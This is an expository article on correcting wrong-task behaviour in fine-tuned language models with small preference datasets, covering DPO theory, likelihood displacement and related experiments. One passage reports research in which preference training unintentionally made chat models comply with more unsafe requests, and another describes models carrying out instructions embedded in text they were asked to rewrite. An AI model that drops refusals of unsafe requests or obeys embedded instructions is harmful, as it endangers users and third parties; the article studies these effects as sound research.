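# Changing a fine-tuned language model's task behaviour with small preference datasets

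## What supervised fine-tuning and preference optimisation do

Fine-tuning trains a language model further on a small, chosen set of examples, after it has learned from a very large body of text. Developers use it to fit a general model to a particular job. Sometimes the model learns to do a different job well instead. For example, it answers a question that it should have rewritten, or guesses when it should have asked for more information. One possible remedy is a short second stage of training on preference data, in which each example pairs a wanted response with an unwanted one. Researchers have asked how few such examples can change a model's behaviour, and whether the change lasts when users word their requests differently or developers train the model again.

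### Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning

Given a prompt, a language model computes a score for every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities for the next token. Software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again until the response is complete. The probability of the whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so a model and a prompt define a probability distribution over all possible responses.

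A language model assigns probabilities to possible responses, and training can redirect it by shifting those probabilities. Suppose a prompt asks for a clearer version of a question, and the model puts 70% of its probability on answers to the question, 25% on rewrites and 5% on everything else (these figures are invented). Most users will see an answer. Because the model already produces some rewrites, training can make them more likely without teaching it anything new about rewriting.

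Pretraining produces the initial distribution. It adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to predict each next token in a very large corpus. According to *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following* (Farajidizaji and Raina, 2026), this gives the model broad linguistic and factual knowledge but does not guarantee that it will follow an instruction or infer which task the user has in mind. A question in the corpus may come before an answer, another question or an advertisement.

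In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers collect example prompts and responses and train the model to reproduce the responses, again token by token. The model learns whatever patterns the examples share, and OpenAI's developer guide *Fine-Tuning Techniques* (2025) warns that it will replicate the features it finds in them. Cao, Ye and Ng (2025) note that developers typically build writing assistants by SFT alone, which trains the model to match a single reference text even though most passages have several good revisions.

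The running example is an editing assistant of this sort, instructed to rewrite a user's question more clearly. A user submits "why my basil leafs go yellow i water it every day", and the assistant replies that yellow leaves often point to overwatering and that the soil should dry out between waterings. The advice may well be sound, but the user wanted a better-worded question, perhaps to post on a gardening forum.

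### Doing the wrong task

Wrong-task behaviour is competent output for a task other than the intended one, which is what the developer wants the model to do with that kind of input. Two other failures can look similar. The model may be unable to rewrite text at all, or it may do the intended task badly, as in the poor rewrite "Why basil leaf is yellow when water every day?" Each failure needs a different remedy. A model that cannot rewrite needs to learn how, and one that rewrites badly needs better examples of rewriting. A model that answers a question instead of rewriting it needs only to apply an ability it already has.

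An evaluator can rule out missing ability as the cause of a failure by checking whether the model succeeds on the same material when nothing interferes. Farajidizaji and Raina based their study on this check. They tested instruction-tuned models from the open Qwen3.5 family, with 0.8 billion to 27 billion parameters, on the same items under two instructions. The ordinary instruction was to give the usual answer, such as the correct option in a multiple-choice question. The unusual instruction was to give an incorrect option, the opposite of a text's sentiment, or twice the answer to a sum. They then measured how often a model gave the ordinary correct answer under the unusual instruction, counting only items it had got right under the ordinary one.

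On a set of school reading-comprehension questions, the smallest model failed in this way on 95.7% of the items it could solve, and the largest on 4.2%. Counting only items the model can solve matters most where ability is low. On MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems, the smallest model solved only 8.7% of the items under the normal instruction, so its behaviour on the rest shows little about whether it follows instructions. Larger models did not always fail less often. The 27-billion-parameter model solved 97% of those problems but reverted to the undoubled answer more often than the 9-billion-parameter model.

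This design shows that a model can do the task it falls back on, which doesn't quite show that it can do the task requested. For multiple choice the inference is safe, because picking a wrong option takes no skill beyond knowing the right one. Solving a problem and doubling the result, when told not to explain, may be harder for a very small model. For the editing assistant, the better control is to have it rewrite statements. If it rewrites statements well but answers questions instead of rewriting them, ability is not the problem.

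*LLMs can be easily Confused by Instructional Distractions* (Hwang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) measures almost exactly the editing assistant's fault. Its benchmark of 2,000 items asks a model to rewrite, proofread, translate or restyle a text that itself contains a problem or a request. When asked to proofread a request for a JavaScript function, GPT-4o wrote the function. Across six models, the average success rate was 73.8% when the text was a mathematics problem and 5.1% when it was a passage ending in a comprehension question. GPT-4o was clearly able to rewrite, since it succeeded on 93 of 100 mathematics problems, but it succeeded on none of 100 passages with questions. The researchers checked the failures on the passages by hand and found that most were attempts to answer the questions.

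Their scoring method is as useful as their result. A judge model answered two or three yes-or-no questions about each output to show which task had been performed. For a French translation of a multiple-choice question, it checked whether the text was in French, whether it was still in multiple-choice format and whether any options were missing. A fluent, correct solution to the question would fail these checks, even though a translation in stilted French would pass. For the passages, they also compared the lengths of the output and input, a cruder check that needs no judge, because a rewritten or translated text should be roughly as long as the original. Most outputs were under 200 tokens, far shorter than the inputs.

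So an evaluator should first identify which task each output attempts, then score quality only among the outputs that attempt the intended task. Scoring quality first hides the fault, because the basil advice could score well on general helpfulness or factual accuracy. For the editing assistant, the evaluator should report the share of outputs that are rewrites and the quality of those rewrites.

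Hwang and colleagues tested finished models from 2024 and earlier, so their results can't show which stage of training produced the habit, and newer models may do better. Their passages were also long, which made the task harder. In a separate translation test, GPT-4o succeeded on 31% of items averaging 362 tokens and on 2% of items averaging 3,007. A one-line question about basil may be easier. Rewording the prompt helped only a little, which leaves training as the other obvious place to intervene. When Hwang and colleagues told Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, to treat any embedded question as text and leave it unsolved, its success rate at translating the passages reached only 13%.

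### Preference pairs and DPO

A preference pair consists of one prompt and two responses, one marked chosen and the other rejected. For the editing assistant a pair might look like this:

| Part of the pair | Text |
|---|---|
| Prompt | Rewrite the user's question so that it is clearer. Question: "why my basil leafs go yellow i water it every day" |
| Chosen response | Why are the leaves on my basil plant turning yellow even though I water it every day? |
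| Rejected response | Yellow leaves on basil often mean too much water. Let the top of the soil dry out before you water it again. |

An SFT example would contain only the prompt and the rewrite. The preference pair adds an explicit example of what to avoid. Here, the rejected response has no errors in its English or its gardening content, but it performs a different task from the rewrite.

Preference optimisation raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one. It is normally the last stage of training, after pretraining and SFT, though some developers now add reinforcement learning aimed at reasoning. OpenAI recommends running SFT on some of the chosen responses first, so that preference training starts with a model already close to the wanted behaviour.

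The older way to use preferences, reinforcement learning from human feedback, takes two steps. Developers train a separate reward model to predict which response people will favour, then train the language model to produce responses that score highly. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed how to train the language model directly on preference pairs, without a reward model. This method, DPO, is now the most widely used form of preference optimisation. They described the goal as selecting among the things a model has learned. For example, a model should have learned that a common misconception exists, but should not repeat it as often as people do. Getting a model to rewrite rather than answer is the same kind of selection.

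DPO compares the model in training with a reference model, which is a frozen copy, usually of the SFT model. For each pair, the software computes how much more or less likely the rewrite is than under the reference model, and does the same for the answer. If the rewrite has become twice as likely and the answer half as likely, the ratio of their probabilities has shifted fourfold in favour of the rewrite. Training adjusts the parameters to increase that shift, with most weight on pairs where the ratio has so far moved towards the answer. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler version without this weighting could make the model's output degenerate.

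Only the ratio between the two responses' probabilities matters. If both probabilities double, the ratio stays the same. It again shifts fourfold towards the rewrite if the rewrite's probability halves while the answer's falls to an eighth, even though both responses are now less likely. The formula in the next section shows why.

The setting β (beta) controls how strongly training holds the model to the reference. It multiplies the measured change in log probability before that change enters the training objective. With a high β, a small change is enough to satisfy the objective, so the updates fade and the model stays close to where it began. At β = 0.1, a pair needs ten times as large a change to have the same effect as at β = 1. OpenAI's service accepts values from 0 to 2, and its guide suggests starting around 1 but uses 0.1 in its worked example. When the aim is to redirect a model,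 too high a β may leave the old task in place, but lowering it too far may disturb behaviour that nobody wanted to change.

Keeping two copies of a large model takes a lot of memory, and many developers avoid it with LoRA (low-rank adaptation). LoRA freezes the original weights and, for each selected weight matrix, trains two thin matrices whose product is added to it. A matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 has about 16.8 million entries, while two LoRA matrices of rank 16 have about 131,000 between them, under 1% as many. These additions, called an adapter, can be removed later. An older version of the *TRL documentation*, for Hugging Face's widely used training library, describes merging the adapter from SFT into the model, training a new adapter with DPO, and unloading the new one whenever the software needs the reference model. Merging matters because the reference model should include what the model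 learned in SFT.

### Where the responses come from

In reinforcement learning, the "policy" is the model that produces the behaviour. On-policy responses are sampled from the model being trained, while off-policy responses come from any other source, such as a person, a different model or an old dataset. In the basil pair, the rejected answer would be on-policy if a developer ran the assistant and kept what it wrote, and an editor's rewrite would be off-policy.

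The original DPO recipe samples both responses from the SFT model and has people label them. These responses start on-policy but become slightly off-policy as training changes the model. *Learning to Clarify* (2024), which trains models to ask a clarifying question when a request is ambiguous, keeps sampling from the current model throughout training. A classifier first checks which action each sampled response performs. If the model answered when it should have asked, the response becomes the rejected half of a pair. If the action was right, a simulated user continues the conversation, and the exchange is labelled chosen or rejected based on the outcome.

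Anyscale, a company that sells computing infrastructure for AI, advises developers that preference tuning works best on responses from the model they are tuning. Thinking Machines, another AI company, recommends only that the preference data resemble what the starting model already produces, in its documentation page *Direct Preference Optimization (DPO)*. There is reason to expect this to matter for wrong-task behaviour, since lowering the probability of an answer the assistant would never have written may do little about the answers it does write. Neither company's page reports an experiment that tests this, so for now it is practitioners' advice.

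### How small is small

"Small" here means from about ten preference pairs to a few thousand. General-purpose sets are far larger. For *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) collected 63,967 instructions, drew four responses to each from a pool of 17 models and had GPT-4 score them, which gave 340,025 pairs. Those pairs are off-policy for nearly any model later trained on them. *When Data Is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) compares five open preference datasets, including TuluDPO, with 272,898 pairs, and a mixture called ORPO, with 44,218. OpenAI uses 500 pairs, 400 of them for training, in a demonstration of changing a customer-service model's tone, but says in its guide that more is generally better and mentions thousands to tens of thousands.

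The contrast is smaller for a single task. Djuhera and colleagues classified the prompts by type and found that only about 2–6% of each general set involved editing. That is roughly 900 to 2,700 pairs in the ORPO mixture, so a developer with a thousand pairs for one editing fault may have as many editing pairs as a large public collection. Most of the public pairs also presumably target something other than that fault. Cui and colleagues had GPT-4 rate truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness as well as instruction-following, and a pair chosen on those scores will often contrast a better answer with a worse one.

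A person can also read through all of a small set. When Djuhera and colleagues scored the pairs with an independent reward model, its ranking matched the marked order in only 70–80% of cases for four of the five datasets, though some of the mismatch may be the reward model's error. The match was better for a set of code examples, and they suggest this may be because a bug is easier to spot than a slight difference in quality. It should be at least as easy to see whether a response rewrites a question or answers it, which is one reason to hope that fewer pairs will be enough.

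OpenAI's own advice favours SFT instead. In its guide, OpenAI lists correcting instruction-following failures among the uses of SFT, recommends DPO for things like tone and style, and warns against using DPO for completely new tasks. That warning need not apply to an assistant that already rewrites statements well, since rewriting is not new to it. But it is still fair to ask why a developer whose assistant answers questions instead of rewriting them should use preference pairs at all, when more and better examples of rewriting might fix the problem.

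## Why imitation can teach the wrong task, and what preference pairs can correct

### Two tasks with the same loss

A developer can count on more examples of rewriting to fix the editing assistant only if some of them contain questions. The reason lies in the loss, the number that training tries to make small. For a prompt $x$ and a reference response with tokens $y_1$ to $y_L$, the SFT loss is

$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_{l=1}^{L} \log \pi(y_l \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{l-1})$$

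where $\pi$ stands for the probability the model gives to each reference token, given the prompt and the reference tokens before it. (Logarithms here are natural ones.) A token with probability 1 adds nothing to the loss, and a token with probability 0.5 adds 0.69. The only way to lower the total is to make the reference responses more likely on the training prompts. No other prompt enters the formula.

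Suppose the assistant's developers collected 2,000 untidy statements from emails and reports, each paired with an editor's version. One input reads "meeting is thurs now cos of the strike", and the reference is "The meeting is now on Thursday because of the strike." At least two rules fit this set. One is to restate every input in clear, formal English. The other is to respond formally, restating statements but answering questions. None of the training inputs is a question, so both rules prescribe the same output for all 2,000. If a model gives each token of a 15-token reference a probability of 0.8, its loss on that example is 3.35 whichever rule it follows.

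Adding another 20,000 statements, or training until the loss is close to zero, would still leave both rules fitting the data equally well. The data needs an example on which the rules disagree. If a model that follows the second rule gives the rewritten basil question a probability of one in a thousand, its loss on that example is 6.9, and training now has an error to correct. So SFT can in principle repair this fault if the data includes rewritten questions. Preference pairs also need to include questions, because a pair that ranks a good rewrite of a statement above a clumsy one doesn't show the model how to handle them.

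When the data leave a tie, the model's starting tendencies and the way updates spread between prompts decide the outcome. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, give a formula for the spread. After one small training step on a prompt $x_u$, the predictions on some other prompt $x_o$ change by approximately

$$\Delta \log \pi(\cdot \mid x_o) \approx -\eta \, A(x_o)\, K(x_o, x_u)\, G(x_u)$$

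Here $\eta$ is the step size and $G$ is the gap between the model's current prediction on the training prompt and the reference. $K$ measures how much a parameter change made for one input also changes the output for the other, so it reflects how similar the two inputs are to the model. $A$ depends only on the current predictions for $x_o$ and keeps the probabilities summing to one. In a small network trained to read handwritten digits, a training step on an image of a 4 also raised the probability of the label "4" for images of a 9, because the two digits look alike.

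The basil prompt begins with the same instruction as every training prompt, so $K$ is probably large and training on statements will change the model's response to it. But the references share a formal tone and complete sentences, which are as typical of a formal answer as of a formal rewrite. If the model already favoured answering questions, nothing in the 2,000 examples discourages that. *Large Language Model Post-Training*, a 2026 survey, makes the similar but more general point that examples that mainly reinforce style or format among responses a model can already reach may do little more than reshape its tendencies.

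### What SFT carries from one prompt to another

Ren and Sutherland also measured the spread directly. They fine-tuned small open models, with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters, on 5,000 examples from a public preference dataset. Every 25 updates, they recorded how likely the model was to produce various responses to 500 of the training prompts.

The chosen responses, which SFT used as training targets, grew more likely throughout training. The rejected responses, which SFT never uses, also grew slightly more likely at first and only later declined. ChatGPT's rephrasings of the chosen response followed the same pattern, while strings of random English words became less likely from the start. Ren and Sutherland explain the rise and fall by two opposing effects. Learning one response raises the probability of similar responses, but it also lowers the probability of all other responses because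 probabilities must sum to one. The first effect weakens as the model fits its training targets.

One kind of response, the reference answer to a different training prompt, kept gaining probability under the wrong prompt until training ended, though more slowly than the right answer did. Training on that answer with its own prompt strongly raises its probability, and part of the increase carries over to other prompts. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this explains some hallucinations after SFT, in which a model answers question A with phrases or facts from its training answer to question B. This remains a hypothesis, because a response's log probability can rise a good deal and still be far too low for the response ever to appear.

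For the editing assistant, the finding matters most if the SFT data mix tasks. Suppose the same company trains one model both to rewrite text and to answer customers' gardening questions. The phrase "yellow leaves on basil often mean" then also becomes more likely when the model is given the editing instruction, although no editing example contains it. The source of the references may matter too. By the same measure of influence, ChatGPT's responses all counted as very similar, even when their meanings differed greatly, so references from a single chatbot could raise the probability of that chatbot's answers as well as its rewrites. Ren and Sutherland did not test an editing task.

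### From a reward to the DPO loss

SFT lowers the probability of the unwanted answer only indirectly, by raising the probability of the answers in its training data. DPO's loss includes a term that directly lowers the unwanted answer's probability.

Rafailov and colleagues start from the objective of reinforcement learning from human feedback. Let $r(x,y)$ be a reward, a number that is higher for responses people favour. Training looks for the model $\pi$ that maximises

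$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right)$$

The first term is the average reward of responses sampled from the model. The second contains the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the same responses. The divergence is zero when the model matches the reference model and grows as the model moves away from it. A larger β penalizes this movement more.

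Dividing by $-\beta$ turns this into a minimisation of the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}) - r/\beta$. Now define a new distribution

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever constant makes the probabilities sum to one. With this definition, the quantity to minimise equals $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) - \log Z(x)$. The constant does not depend on $\pi$, and the KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero when $\pi = \pi^*$. So the best model takes the reference model's probabilities and multiplies each by $e^{r/\beta}$, then rescales.

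Computing $Z(x)$ would mean summing over every possible response, which is impractical. DPO gets round this by solving for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The Bradley–Terry model, a standard account of choices between two options, puts the probability that people prefer $y^+$ to $y^-$ at $\sigma(r^+ - r^-)$, where $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$. Both responses belong to the same prompt, so $\beta \log Z(x)$ cancels in the subtraction. Substituting the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, for $\pi^*$ and making the recorded choices as probable as possible gives the DPO loss for one pair:

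$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma(m), \qquad m = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}$$

The quantity $m$ is the margin. Before the first training step, the model and the reference model are identical, so both ratios are 1 and the margin is 0. Since $\sigma(0) = 1/2$, the loss starts at $\ln 2$, or 0.693, for every pair and every β. A first logged loss far from 0.693 suggests that the software is comparing the model with something other than its own starting point.

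The gradient of the loss, whose negative gives the direction of each update, is

$$\nabla L_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\, \sigma(-m) \left[\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x) - \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)\right]$$

The first term in the brackets is the one SFT uses, and the second lowers the probability of the rejected response. The factor $\sigma(-m)$ is the weight from the previous section, which starts at 0.5 and shrinks as the margin grows.

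Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, derive the result of perfect training with direct preference optimisation (DPO). If a share α of raters prefers the chosen response, the final odds of chosen against rejected equal the reference model's odds multiplied by $(\alpha/(1-\alpha))^{1/\beta}$. When everyone agrees, that factor is infinite. Pairs whose rejected response does the wrong task come close to this case, because nobody who has read the editing instruction would prefer the gardening advice. The loss therefore sets no stopping point for these pairs, and the learning rate and number of steps decide how far the model moves.

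### A worked example with two responses

This example uses β = 0.1, the default that Rafailov and colleagues used, and assumes that the assistant can give only two responses to the basil prompt, the rewrite and the answer. Allowing only two responses is a large simplification, but it makes the arithmetic exact.

Suppose the assistant rewrites 2% of the time and the developer wants 90%. The odds of a rewrite must increase 441-fold, from 2 to 98 to 90 to 10. In log odds, that is a rise of 6.09, from −3.89 to 2.20. Multiplying by β = 0.1 gives a margin of 0.61, and the loss, $-\log \sigma(0.61)$, is 0.43. The behaviour therefore changes almost completely while the loss falls only from 0.69 to 0.43, which looks like an unfinished run.

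If a behaviour starts with a probability of one in a million, the same margin also multiplies its odds by 441, but this raises the probability to only about 0.04%. The loss is again 0.43, yet a user would see no difference in the model's behaviour.

| Rewrites at the start | Rewrites at a margin of 0.61 | Margin that gives 90% | Loss at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 99.3% | 0.33 | 0.54 |
| 2% | 90% | 0.61 | 0.43 |
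| 0.1% | 31% | 0.91 | 0.34 |
| 1 in a million | 0.04% | 1.60 | 0.18 |

The loss measures how far the odds have moved, and the starting probability determines whether that is far enough to change behaviour. A low loss therefore does not show that behaviour has changed. An attempt to train pirate speech, described in a later section, may have failed because the odds did not move far enough from their starting point. Developers also cannot compare losses across settings of β. At β = 1, the move from 2% to 90% gives a margin of 6.09 and a loss of about 0.002.

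Reward accuracy, a common training statistic, has the same limitation. It is the share of pairs with a positive margin, so it counts any movement in the right direction as a success. Chen and colleagues prefer ranking accuracy, the share of pairs in which the model gives the chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one. In the one-in-a-million case, reward accuracy would be 100% and ranking accuracy zero. They found that four open preference-tuned models of about 7 billion parameters had ranking accuracies of 40–42% on a public validation set, or 53–54% after an adjustment for length. Perfect training would have given median values between 73% and 99%, depending on the model and the adjustment. They also found that DPO seldom corrects pairs that the reference model ranks in the wrong order.

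This measure is stricter than the aim of getting an assistant to rewrite text instead of answering it, because it compares the probabilities of two particular texts. An assistant could rewrite nine times out of ten, in many different wordings, and still give the editor's exact wording a lower probability than one short, stock answer. Sampling responses and counting the rewrites would test the aim directly. General preference sets also contain many pairs whose responses differ only slightly in quality. By the formula above, with β = 0.1, agreement among about 65% of raters would be enough to justify the 441-fold shift, and raters should agree far more often when one response does the wrong task.

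The two-response case also gives no reason to choose DPO over SFT. Raising the probability of one response lowers the other's, so SFT on the rewrite would have the same effect, with a loss that is easier to interpret (3.91 when rewrites have a probability of 2%, 0.11 at 90%). The argument for pairs depends on all the other responses a real model can give. SFT on one rewrite may initially also raise the probability of answers that share its style, as Ren and Sutherland saw with rejected responses, while DPO explicitly penalises the rejected answer.

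Preference training is useful only if its effect extends to answers and rewrites outside the training pairs. Ren and Sutherland found some evidence that it does. When they ran DPO, rephrasings of the rejected responses lost probability faster than rephrasings of the chosen ones, although the model trained on neither set of rephrasings. But both sets lost probability, and so did the chosen responses themselves. They could all lose probability because the model also assigns probability to other responses, which can increase.

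### Where the lost probability goes

The DPO loss depends only on a ratio, so the fourfold shift in the previous section's example gives a loss of 0.63 at β = 0.1 whether the rewrite's probability doubles or halves. The halving is a case of likelihood displacement, in which the chosen response loses probability although the margin grows. The rejected response must then lose probability too, so some third response must have gained it.

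In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) gave a model a statement and had it say whether it agreed, using one-token responses. They first ran SFT on the chosen tokens, then DPO on a single prompt. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" dropped from 0.99 to 0.03 at its lowest, averaged over ten runs. Most of the notable gains went to other spellings of "yes", a harmless shift that they call benign. When they trained OLMo-1B, a smaller open model, to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 and that of "Yes" rose sharply. They call this catastrophic displacement because the probability went to a response with the opposite meaning.

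Earlier researchers had blamed displacement on long responses, on conflicts between many examples or on the SFT stage. One prompt with one-token responses rules out the first two, and Razin and colleagues saw similar results without SFT. Their own explanation is geometric. A language model computes a hidden state, a long list of numbers that summarises the text so far, and scores each token by multiplying that state with a vector $W$ belonging to the token. Training on a pair moves the state in the direction $W_{y^+} - W_{y^-}$. For any other token $z$, they show that

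$$\frac{d}{dt} \log \pi(z \mid x) \;\propto\; \langle W_z,\; W_{y^+} - W_{y^-} \rangle$$

apart from a term that is the same for every token. Whatever the two vectors have in common cancels in the subtraction. "No" and "Never" presumably share most of their negative meaning, so what remains may point somewhere irrelevant, and any token whose vector lies that way gains.

For longer responses the hidden states matter too. The theory leads to a score for each pair, the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES). Add up the model's hidden states over the chosen response to get $H^+$, do the same for the rejected response to get $H^-$, and compute

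$$\text{CHES} = \langle H^+, H^- \rangle - \lVert H^+ \rVert^2$$

A high score means that the two responses look alike to the model. Razin and colleagues ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback by this score and ran DPO on groups of 512 pairs from different points in the ranking. The higher the group's scores, the more probability the chosen responses lost, and in the lowest-scoring groups the chosen responses gained. Counting the edits that separate the two texts did not predict the damage. (CHES is one way to select pairs. A later section covers another, preference variance.)

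They then tried to make two chat models refuse more unsafe requests. For each request, they sampled two responses from the model and marked refusals as chosen. The models already refused often, so for over 70% of the prompts both responses were refusals, and a reward model picked the better one. Training on these pairs cut the refusal rate on the training prompts from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B. When they kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores, refusal rates rose instead. Those pairs tended to contain one refusal and one compliant response.

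An editing assistant could have the same problem in reverse. If it rewrites only 2% of questions and answers the rest, two sampled responses will both be answers 96% of the time. A developer who ranks each pair by quality would then train mostly on pairs of answers, which teach nothing about rewriting and may shift probability to any kind of response. Pairing a rewrite with an answer should be safer because the responses differ in kind. But it may still carry some risk, because before the adjustment for length, high scores often went to pairs whose rejected response was longer, and answers tend to be longer than rewritten questions.

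### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland instead trace the loss to how likely the rejected response was initially. A model turns its scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates each score and divides by the total. When training lowers one response through softmax, every other response's score rises in proportion to the probability it already has. The most likely of these responses gains the most, and after the division its gain can lower the others' probabilities. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect.

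The table shows one such step, using invented probabilities and a step size of 1. It treats four responses to the basil prompt as separate options and includes only the downward push on the rejected response.

| Response | Before | After a push against the forum answer | After a push against the usual answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant's usual answer | 90% | 95.4% | 88.4% |
| A rewrite | 8% | 3.7% | 9.4% |
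| Something else | 1.9% | 0.8% | 2.1% |
| An answer copied from a gardening forum | 0.1% | 0.02% | 0.11% |

The forum answer started with almost no probability, yet training against it more than halved the probability of a rewrite and shifted the difference to the usual answer. Training against the usual answer raised the probability of everything else. The result would be less extreme in a real model, because the forum answer resembles the usual one and training against it would lower both to some extent, while training toward the chosen answer would make a rewrite more likely. Still, a developer who takes rejected answers from sources other than the model could strengthen the habit they meant to remove.

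Ren and Sutherland prove the effect for a simple classifier and looked for signs of it in language models. During DPO on responses from other sources, every response they tracked became less likely, but the log probability of the model's own top choices, taken token by token, rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data. This was a larger rise than that of the chosen responses during SFT, which went from −130 to −90. As the top choices become more dominant, a model becomes more prone to repeating phrases.

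It is more useful to keep "likelihood displacement" for the observed fall in the likelihood of chosen responses and "squeezing effect" for one of its causes, although *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) treats the terms as synonyms. The distinction matters because different causes call for different pairs. A developer avoids displacement caused by similarity by not pairing responses that are too similar, and avoids squeezing by not rejecting responses that the model would hardly ever produce. Ren and Sutherland regard the two explanations as compatible. For models that handle both images and text, *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) also traces squeezing to "easy negatives", rejected responses that the model already separates well from the chosen ones. Their loss is small, but the factor $\sigma(-m)$ does not shrink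 fast enough to remove their effect on training.

### Likelihood over-optimisation

Shi, Land and colleagues (2024) found in *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that keeping the chosen responses as likely as possible can also make a model worse. They trained models of 7 billion and 35 billion parameters with DPO and two related methods, then used a reward model to compare the outputs with those of GPT-3.5-Turbo and other chatbots on 433 varied prompts.

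Models performed best when they assigned the chosen responses a moderate likelihood. Raising that likelihood or widening the gap between chosen and rejected responses did not reliably help. Very wide gaps were associated with worse output, especially after about 1,000 steps. Shi and colleagues attribute this pattern to output diversity. Up to a point, models that assigned the chosen responses a slightly lower likelihood gave more diverse outputs and did better on new prompts, while those that assigned a higher likelihood recalled facts better.

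It is doubtful how much of this applies to the editing assistant. The experiments measured general quality across many kinds of request, where variety is an advantage, but a rewritten question needs little variety. The scale also differs, since 1,000 steps at the experiments' batch size of 32 use 32,000 pairs, while a developer with 1,000 pairs completes one pass in 32 steps. Many passes or a high learning rate could still push training too far on a small dataset.

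Shi and colleagues propose two warning signs that can be measured without a judge. The first is entropy over the ten most likely next tokens, which measures how evenly probability is spread among them. Under DPO, entropy rose and then fell, and quality often began to drop when entropy started falling. The second is a decline in the total probability of those ten tokens, which leads to random output and sometimes a mixture of languages. For a wrong-task fault, the first sign is ambiguous because entropy should also fall when the model stops splitting probability between answering and rewriting.

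### The usual remedies

The most common remedy adds the SFT loss on the chosen response to the DPO loss:

$$L = L_{\text{DPO}} - \lambda \log \pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)$$

The extra term, weighted by λ, depends on the chosen response's probability, so it separates the two outcomes that DPO alone scores equally. With λ = 1, the loss is 1.39 higher when the rewrite's probability halves than when it doubles. The term's gradient also persists after a large margin has weakened DPO's. In the refusal experiment, Razin and colleagues found that the term prevented the fall in refusals but helped less than removing the similar pairs. Shi and colleagues found that it had little effect on quality when it barely changed the likelihoods, and that it does not protect against over-optimisation.

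A higher β makes the updates fade sooner, which leaves less time for probability to drift but is a drawback when the model's behaviour has to change a lot. Each update is scaled by $\beta\,\sigma(-m)$. After the 441-fold shift in the worked example, this factor is 0.035 at β = 0.1 and 0.002 at β = 1, so training at β = 1 has nearly stopped by the time rewrites reach 90%. At that setting, a behaviour that began at one in a million would stall long before users noticed it. Rafailov and colleagues used β = 0.5 for summarisation.

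Two other proposals address squeezing. Ren and Sutherland ran SFT on both the chosen and the rejected responses before DPO, so that the rejected ones were no longer improbable when DPO began to push their probability down. The resulting model was slightly worse than the ordinary one before DPO, but after four passes of DPO, ChatGPT preferred its responses in 69% of comparisons and Claude in 60%. SFT on more answers seems unwise for an assistant that already answers too often, and it is unnecessary if the assistant wrote the rejected responses, since those are already probable enough. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* changes the optimiser rather than the data, favouring parameter settings around which the loss is fairly flat. Its theory predicts that this reduces squeezing.

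On-policy pairs address the same cause through the data, because training on them lowers the probability of responses the model was already likely to give, as in the last column of the squeezing table. This supports Anyscale's advice to train on the model's own responses. However, the pairs that made Llama refuse less were also on-policy, so being on-policy is not enough. The two responses must also differ in the behaviour to be changed, which here means performing different tasks.

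Chosen responses are therefore harder to collect than rejected ones. If the model produces a rewrite 2% of the time, a developer needs about 50 samples on average to find one, which is practical for a few hundred prompts. If the rate is one in a million, sampling is impractical and someone has to write the rewrites. Because the model is so unlikely to produce them itself in that case, a round of SFT on those examples should come before DPO.

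## Experiments that show fine-tuned models doing the wrong task

To find out whether fine-tuning causes wrong-task behaviour, researchers have to compare a model before and after training, and they have mostly done so with tasks simpler than editing. Tests on finished models can still show how common the behaviour is and what sets it off. (The same kind of fault also appears as answering when the model should ask, or translating into the wrong language. The next section covers attempts to correct both.)

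### The same text under opposite instructions

Farajidizaji and Raina used the same texts under the ordinary and the unusual instructions, so the difficulty of the texts can't explain the difference in behaviour. For multiple-choice questions and sentiment, the software compared the model's scores for the permitted next tokens (A, B, C and D, or "positive" and "negative") and took the highest-scoring one as the answer. The model therefore could not refuse, hedge or reply in a form that the software misread.

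The table gives failure rates on four more of their datasets, as percentages of the items each model could solve. Each figure is an average over three wordings of the instruction.

| Parameters | School science questions | Film reviews | Financial news | Arithmetic word problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion | 79.8 | 93.6 | 97.7 | 60.8 |
| 2 billion | 92.1 | 84.1 | 94.1 | 24.2 |
| 4 billion | 36.1 | 36.8 | 32.5 | 25.2 |
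| 9 billion | 20.1 | 49.9 | 57.3 | 4.2 |
| 27 billion | 0.5 | 8.6 | 2.4 | 5.6 |

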